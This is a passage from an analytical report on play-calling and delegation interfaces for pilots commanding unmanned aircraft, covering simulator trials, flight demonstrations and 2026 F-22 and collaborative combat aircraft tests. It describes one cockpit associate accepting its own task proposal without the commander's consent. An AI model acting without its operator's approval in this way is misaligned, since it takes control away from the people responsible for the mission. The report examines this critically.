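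The pilots followed 55 of the assistant's 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of its 17 proposals, which Strenzke takes as a sign that the advice was good. But he also observed that some pilots rejected most proposals, even helpful ones, while others accepted poor ones, such as a task that had an aircraft only fly along a route it should have scouted. As in the laboratory experiments, the overall rate of agreement reveals neither mistake. The assistant never explained why it proposed adding a task, and Strenzke expected explanations to make pilots' decisions faster and better.

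### Software that steps in

A later Munich system could act when the crew was too busy to respond. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an "associate" that works out what each pilot is doing from button presses, speech and eye movements. It compares this with what the mission requires and estimates whether the pilot can handle the workload. If a pilot has overlooked something but has time to deal with it, the associate only points it out. If the pilot is overloaded, it simplifies the job, for example by offering a solution the pilot can accept by pressing a button. It takes over a task only if the pilot can't cope and the risk is high.

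In one mission, the commander was busy with one unmanned aircraft and forgot to have the next leg of the helicopter's route scouted. The associate had the planner propose the missing task, then accepted the proposal on its own because the helicopter was about to reach that leg. The pilot later rated this very helpful.

The software's acceptance of its own proposal helped because the commander had forgotten the task. But a commander might leave a leg unscouted on purpose, to keep an aircraft free for the landing zone. A record of button presses and eye movements may not show whether the commander forgot or chose to wait, and software that accepts its own proposal acts without the commander's consent when the commander is least likely to notice. That risk may be worth taking for scouting, but not for an attack.

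Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the military pilots who had experienced them. The pilots found 87% of the interventions useful and felt supported in 84%, but they clearly understood which kind of help they were getting in only 78%. Because the interventions involved a small number of pilots, these percentages may not generalize to others.

The events in the trial are stronger evidence than the ratings. According to Brand and Schulte, the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. But they didn't run the same missions without the associate, so the trial can't show how often crews would have caught such mistakes themselves, or whether they relaxed because they expected the software to help.

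In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) tested a planning agent with military pilots in a helicopter simulator. The commander also had to handle requests from other users to borrow the unmanned aircraft, and the agent worked out how to fit each request into the mission. A commander who leaves this planning to the agent may get a workable plan sooner but know less about where the aircraft are going.

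### SUMIT's common yardstick

The US Army's SUMIT programme (Synergistic Unmanned Manned Intelligent Teaming) set out to compare complete systems from different companies and studied how autonomy, the interface and decision aids affect an air mission commander. The name dates back to at least 2015, when a University of Central Florida project built simulated missions for air support to ground troops, according to the university's *Synergistic Unmanned Manned Intelligent Teaming (SUMIT)*.

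The later programme used FORCE, a reconfigurable, government-owned helicopter cockpit simulator. *Aviation, Missile Center simulator supports Army readiness* (Bradley, 2019) reports that three vendors would each install their technology in it and that the Army would evaluate all three with the same metrics. Tom Alicia, a research psychologist on the programme, said the vendors were helping the Army learn how to evaluate such systems. The Army was not using the evaluations to choose a winner.

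Infoscitex, one of the three, received a three-year contract. Brown (2017) reports that its software used the Fusion interface and the UxAS route planner, both also developed at the Air Force Research Laboratory. IMPACT's lessons-learned paper had three authors, two of whom worked at Infoscitex. SUMIT could therefore have shown how well technology from a desk-based control station works in a helicopter cockpit.

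No results of the comparison appear to be public. A workshop programme from the University of Minnesota (2023) lists a talk by Alicia on SUMIT. The Army has also developed SCORCH, an aid for a mission commander aboard a helicopter, with a touchscreen cockpit, a movable game-style hand controller, and software that recognises targets. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, describes these features, but its description does not show whether commanders do better with them.

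Common metrics would let the Army rank the three systems, but not explain the ranking. If one vendor's crews found more targets, the reason might be its plays, a clearer map or better target recognition. The Army could learn more by testing each system twice, once with its plays and once with crews using the same software to give each aircraft separate orders.

### When the commander is also flying

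None of these trials isolates play calling. IMPACT's evaluation covered a whole station. Strenzke tested commanders with and without a planning assistant, but they delegated tasks in both conditions. Brand and Schulte collected opinions on a single complete system. The joint NASA experiment with pairs of gamers came closer to doing so, because the same people used plays, sensor tools and manual control, but they weren't pilots and had no cockpit to manage.

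The Munich trials also leave out the hardest case, a commander who is flying. Brand and Schulte explain that unmanned aircraft draw the commander's attention to distant places, so the other pilot has to do more of the work of running the helicopter. A study that measured only the commander's workload would miss this extra work, and a single-seat fighter has no second pilot to do it.

Twenty pilots have evaluated a Playbook interface for single-pilot flight, in which the pilot calls and changes the plays. This is useful evidence on whether a pilot can work with plays in a cockpit, but only indirect evidence on mixed teams. A pilot who delegates part of flying one aircraft is sitting in that aircraft and is likely to notice quickly if it does something unexpected. The leader of a mixed team has to divide work among several aircraft and may be many kilometres from the one that is not doing what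 the leader intended.

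## Flight demonstrations and current test programmes

Only flight tests can show whether the planner, the radios and the flight controls work together when radio links fail, aircraft run early or late, and a bad order can lead to the loss of an aircraft. "Teaming" can mean that a fighter flies in formation with an unmanned aircraft directed by someone on the ground, that a pilot sends commands to one unmanned aircraft, or that a commander calls one play that software divides among several aircraft. The recent flights with US fighters have mostly been of the first two kinds, and the clearest examples of plays outside the simulator come from tests with less demanding vehicles.

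### Playbook in the air, 2009 and 2011

On 23 April 2009, the US Army and NASA used Playbook to direct four vehicles in an urban combat scenario at Fort Ord, California. Two were real, a Yamaha RMAX small unmanned helicopter and a ground rover from Carnegie Mellon University, and two were simulated drones, a Shadow and a Sky Warrior. Shively and Sadler, in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, describe the event as an initial proof of concept. The interface covered four payloads and included voice control from the US Air Force. The helicopter and the rover also coordinated the drop of a slung load.

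A second demonstration followed on 19 May 2011 at Fort Hunter Liggett, also in California. It used two real aircraft, an RMAX and a Boeing ScanEagle (a small fixed-wing drone), and two simulated ones. The plays covered reconnoitring a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops in contact with the enemy. One aircraft's sensor could cue another's.

In Shively and Sadler's example, a single call of the troops-in-contact play gives tasks to three different types of unmanned aircraft. A Predator watches over the troops and looks for a way out, a Shadow tracks the wider situation, and a Fire Scout helicopter drops medical supplies. With waypoints, the operator would have to direct each aircraft separately while the troops were under fire.

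The organisers of the 2011 test planned to collect data on performance and workload, but Shively and Sadler give no figures from either flight. They list reduced workload among the features of the 2009 demonstration but give no baseline. They also do not explain what the planner decided in flight, or whether the operator saw a plan before the vehicles moved. Their charts come from a simulation in which an attack took six steps with separate tools, four with short scripts and two with a play, always ending with the order to fire.

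The two flights showed that a play could direct real vehicles of different kinds. But only half of each team faced real-world difficulties, because a simulated Shadow doesn't drift off course or lose its radio link unless a programmer makes it do so.

### NATO's 15 demonstrations

The same work, under the name DELCON (for "delegation control"), was one of 15 demonstrations that the NATO research group HFM-170 collected from eight countries. NATO had told the group to favour demonstrations over discussions of research papers, according to the opening chapter of the group's report (Draper and van Breda, 2012, *Introduction*). The members met about every six months for three years, and most meetings centred on a demonstration in the host country. Many of the demonstrations used real air, ground or water vehicles.

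Most of the 15 demonstrations did not test plays. In one Canadian demonstration, several people controlled a single unmanned aircraft. Both Swedish demonstrations involved ground vehicles, an American one involved unmanned boats, and the Dutch one compared two ways of listening for a target through a remote vehicle. The closest to a mission commander's job were Germany's, on manned-unmanned teaming, and Britain's, on managing missions from the air. Two other American demonstrations dealt with supervising several vehicles: MUSCIT, an operator interface, and RoboLeader, which used intelligent agents as supervisors.

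The group had no extra money, and each country followed its own research agenda. Countries pooled their resources for a joint demonstration only once. The results therefore can't be combined into an estimate of how much plays help. The meetings were still useful because researchers could watch each other's systems running and criticise the details on the spot.

### One commander and a swarm

Commanders have since used plays to direct far larger groups. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes multi-day exercises at US military training sites. One commander directed the swarm through I3, a virtual reality interface developed by Smart Information Flow Technologies, which holds the Playbook trademark. The commander selected a play and could adjust it slightly. Adams, who worked on the project, said that data from trained commanders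 showed that one person can deploy such a swarm in built-up areas.

This is the best evidence that plays can scale to large numbers of real vehicles, because nobody could direct 100 of them individually. At one order every ten seconds, giving each vehicle a single order would take nearly 17 minutes. But a swarm is easier to command in one respect. If ten of 100 vehicles break down during a search, the rest can probably finish it, and the commander may not need to know which ten failed. A fighter pilot leading four jets armed with missiles needs to know the condition of each one. Unlike that pilot, the swarm commanders also had no aircraft of their own to fly.

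### Orders from another aircraft

Boeing and the Australian government have demonstrated control of three ScanEagles at once from a Wedgetail, an early warning and control aircraft based on the Boeing 737, 120 miles away. AFCEA's *Airborne Robot Command and Control* reports that the ScanEagles received tasks such as searching an area, watching a point and targeting, and sent back live video. These tasks are higher-level orders than waypoints, but a play would have given the three aircraft one shared job.

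Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa ran a test closer to air combat, in which a "battle manager" aboard a flying aircraft used a touchscreen to send orders to AI-controlled aircraft (The Aviationist, *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test*, 2024). The manager flew in an L-39 jet and assigned targets to two L-29 jets, which then worked together, using simulated weapons, to defeat two mock enemy jets (Defense Advancement, *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft*).

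This is the air combat flight that most resembles a play, because the human chose the targets and the jets worked out how to cooperate. But the accounts describe no recommended plan between the manager's order and the attack. Omitting one may be acceptable with two attackers and two targets, when there are only two ways to pair them. With more aircraft, the commander would find it harder to predict the result of an order.

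### Fighter pilots and the MQ-20

Earlier US tests focused on whether software could fly a fighter. CSIS describes a 2017 experiment in which Lockheed Martin paired an unmanned F-16 with a ground station for simulated strikes, and a later Air Force project to load autonomous software into six F-16s. Since October 2025, F-22 pilots have directed unmanned aircraft from the cockpit. The table separates those flights from flights in which crewed and unmanned aircraft only flew together.

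| Flight | Unmanned aircraft | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Nevada | One MQ-20 | Commands from an F-22 pilot |
| Reported February 2026, California | One MQ-20 | Commands from an F-22 pilot, including a patrol and an engagement |
| Summer 2026 | YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A | Flight alongside crewed fighters, which did not control them |
| October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | High-level directives from an F-22 pilot |
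| Reported November 2026 | Several collaborative combat aircraft | Formation flying and air combat tactics among unmanned aircraft |

The first of these took place on 21 October 2025 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics. Lockheed Martin (2025) calls what the pilot sent "control directions", which could mean anything from a heading to a complete task.

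Much of what was new was in the communications. The tablet worked with an F-22 module called GRACE, which should make it easier to add new software to the fighter, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. General Atomics stressed that the US government owned the communications technology. An F-22 that accepts new software easily could later receive a planner and plays, perhaps from a different company.

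A second exercise, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, used a wider range of commands. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists coordinated manoeuvres, waypoint navigation, combat air patrol and the engagement of an airborne threat. These commands differ greatly in how much they leave to the drone. Waypoints fix its path, while combat air patrol is near the top of Playbook's task hierarchy. The exercise used only one MQ-20, so the software did not have to divide work among several drones.

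Military Times (2026) reported this exercise and a flight of more than four hours by General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a prototype collaborative combat aircraft. An operator on the ground gave the commands during that flight. A demonstration reported in June 2026 paired an F-35 with an MQ-20, again using a tablet.

### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force has ordered two types of collaborative combat aircraft into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. Their prototypes carry a "Y" prefix, as in YFQ-44A. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the service expects the first aircraft to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air, and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 should follow.

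Aircrews are working out how to use the aircraft while engineers are still developing them. Air Force Materiel Command describes a YFQ-44A exercise at Edwards, led by the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, in which operators used early experiments to develop tactics and procedures. In July 2026, a Fury completed its first live-fire test, a strike on a simulated target beyond line of sight, according to Stassis. That test isn't evidence of how well a pilot can direct the aircraft.

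That summer, both types flew alongside crewed fighters for the first time, though the fighters did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The flights were still useful, because a pilot can't lead an unmanned aircraft that is unsafe to fly beside. In September, Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described real teaming trials as still to come. The aircraft were also due to join a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

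In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight. The Air Force's announcement, quoted by D'Urso, called the pilot an airborne "quarterback" who was "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". Stassis reports that the Fury's own software interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

Miller had used the same comparison with a quarterback more than 20 years earlier, but here the pilot directed only one aircraft. The pilot gave orders above the level of waypoints, and the aircraft worked out how to carry them out. That is delegation, and the directives may well have resembled plays for one aircraft. But neither account mentions the aircraft sending a plan back to the pilot for approval. If it did not, the pilot could find out how the Fury had interpreted an order only by watching what it did. In the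 valley reconnaissance, the pilot would not discover that the aircraft was flying too low until after it had entered the valley.

The next month, Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, enabled several unmanned aircraft to fly in formation and use tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A team play needs this kind of cooperation because the commander can't coordinate every turn. The commander must also be able to start, change and stop the cooperation, which formation flying alone doesn't test.

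### From one unmanned aircraft to eight

The October flight paired one unmanned aircraft with one fighter. Trevithick reports that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter, and that it isn't clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. In one illustration, CSIS has ten crewed fighters flying alongside 100 unmanned aircraft.

Adding aircraft creates problems that a single one doesn't have. Suppose each unmanned aircraft takes one task and can do any of the tasks. The table shows how many ways the tasks can be assigned and how many pairs of aircraft, counting the fighter, could get in each other's way.

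| Unmanned aircraft | Ways to assign the tasks | Pairs of aircraft to keep apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 36 |

A computer can handle all of these numbers, but the result is hard for the pilot to understand. A pilot who spends five seconds checking each aircraft's part in a plan needs 40 seconds for eight aircraft, which is a long time to look away from a fight. The October flight couldn't test this because the software didn't have to choose between aircraft, and the pilot had no division of work to check.

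Laboratory results don't settle the ratio either. In the RoboFlag experiments, the advantage of flexible control disappeared at eight robots, while in the joint NASA experiment, pairs of gamers managed five aircraft between them. Shively and Sadler asked ten licensed drone pilots how many aircraft one person could normally manage. The answers ranged from five to 20, with an average of 12.8, and a spread that wide is a reason to distrust any ratio based on opinion. The pilots were also discussing commercial drone scenarios with no enemy fire, and they didn't have to manage the number of aircraft they estimated.

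The right number of aircraft per pilot probably also depends on the phase of the mission. A pilot might lead eight on the way to the target, when there are few decisions to make, and only two or three in combat. The others could then follow a play that needs no further orders, such as holding at a safe distance, or pass to another commander.

### Too much data for one pilot

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", Trevithick reports. Cropsey said that operators in general already face an overwhelming mental load, and that a pilot leading unmanned aircraft in a fast battle needs a relatively simple set of decisions.

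His warning is a judgement, and he gives no measurements from the test flights to support it. It still deserves attention because he oversees the service's development and testing and has good reason to want the programme to succeed.

Cropsey was mainly concerned with information coming into the cockpit, whereas plays mainly reduce the orders going out. A pilot can send eight aircraft to search a valley with one call and then receive eight camera pictures, eight fuel states and a stream of possible targets. If each aircraft reports once a minute, the pilot gets a message every seven or eight seconds. A play can reduce this flow if it also limits what the aircraft report. In a search, they might stay silent until they find a vehicle or can no longer finish on time.

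The pilot would also face fewer decisions under what Shively and Sadler call "working agreements", which set out in advance when the software may act alone and when it must involve the operator.

Cropsey compared the interface he wants to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but easy to use. The comparison fits calling a play better than reviewing one. People rarely need to know how a phone has done what they asked, but a commander about to send an armed aircraft towards a target needs to know, at least in outline, how the play will be carried out. Cropsey also wants faster decisions, though he tells his team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt". In play calling, the review is the obvious safeguard, but it is also one of the easiest steps to shorten to save time.

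### Tablets, voice and command aircraft

Most work on cockpit controls has focused on touchscreen tablets, according to Trevithick, and how pilots should give orders has been much debated. A tablet suits plays because the pilot can mark an area on a map and see the proposed routes in the same place. But the pilot has to look down and use a hand, which is difficult in a hard turn and dangerous in a close fight.

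Voice control avoids this, and the 2009 demonstration at Fort Ord included it. But a spoken description of eight routes would take too long and might overlap with radio calls, so a pilot who called a play by voice would still need to glance at a map to check the plan.

Another solution, used in the Wedgetail and L-39 tests, is to put the commander in an aircraft other than the fighter. A large command aircraft has room for bigger screens and several operators, who can read a plan without having to evade missiles at the same time. But it depends on a longer radio link, which an enemy can jam, and operators far from the fight may notice a sudden change later than a pilot in it would.

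The two commanders may also want different things. CSIS imagines F-35s and unmanned aircraft hunting enemy fighters together when a command post learns that other enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post can send the unmanned aircraft to protect it, leaving the F-35s to continue their hunt at greater risk. That could be the right decision for the whole force, but the F-35 pilots would lose their wingmen in the middle of a play.

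Someone therefore has to settle in advance who can cancel a play that another commander has called. The same problem arises in an ordinary handover. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to exchange control of unmanned aircraft during operations. In the helicopter mission, the commander had barred aircraft C from the route because its engine was loud. If another commander took over and received the current routes but not the ban, the planner could send C past the village the next time the plan changed. A handover needs to pass on the play, its constraints and any decisions still waiting for approval.

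A fair test would run the same mission from a fighter cockpit and from a command aircraft, with the same unmanned aircraft and software. It would have to count the fighter pilot's mistakes as well as the commander's, since relieving the pilot of directing the unmanned aircraft could improve the pilot's flying even if those aircraft did no better.

### What a successful flight proves

A demonstration in October 2026 showed that an order sent from an F-22 could reach a Fury in flight and produce the intended kind of behaviour. D'Urso reports that Anduril had already tested the control link with simulated and real hardware. The flight was a stricter test of whether the parts worked together, since any one of dozens could have prevented this result, including some that had worked perfectly on the ground.

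One successful demonstration flight doesn't prove that a system is reliable. By itself, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than one flight in 20 fails, a team would need 59 successes in a row under similar conditions. Engineers have other evidence, such as simulations and component tests, but readers of an announcement usually can't examine it.

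Announcements can also leave out unsuccessful attempts. If a system works half the time and its developers try it five times, they have a 97% chance of at least one success to announce. Nothing suggests this happened in the F-22 flights. But the companies and the Air Force chose what to publish about their own programmes, so readers can infer little about the failure rate from the published successes. To estimate it, they would need to know the number of attempts, the orders the aircraft misinterpreted and the occasions when somebody had to take over.

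As with the simulator trials, researchers would have to compare plays with separate orders to each aircraft to show that plays were responsible for even a perfect record. They would also have to measure the pilots' workload, because a test pilot can complete a short demonstration by working at a pace that nobody could sustain through a long mission. Measuring how well the pilots flew their own aircraft would help to reveal this, since an overloaded pilot may start to save effort there.

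Testing whether pilots catch a bad plan is harder still. In flight, test teams could safely include a plan to search the wrong road among good plans without warning the pilot, but a plan that sends two aircraft through the same point is too dangerous. Such errors are better tested in a simulator. Cropsey made the same general argument for finding mistakes in virtual tests before risking lives.
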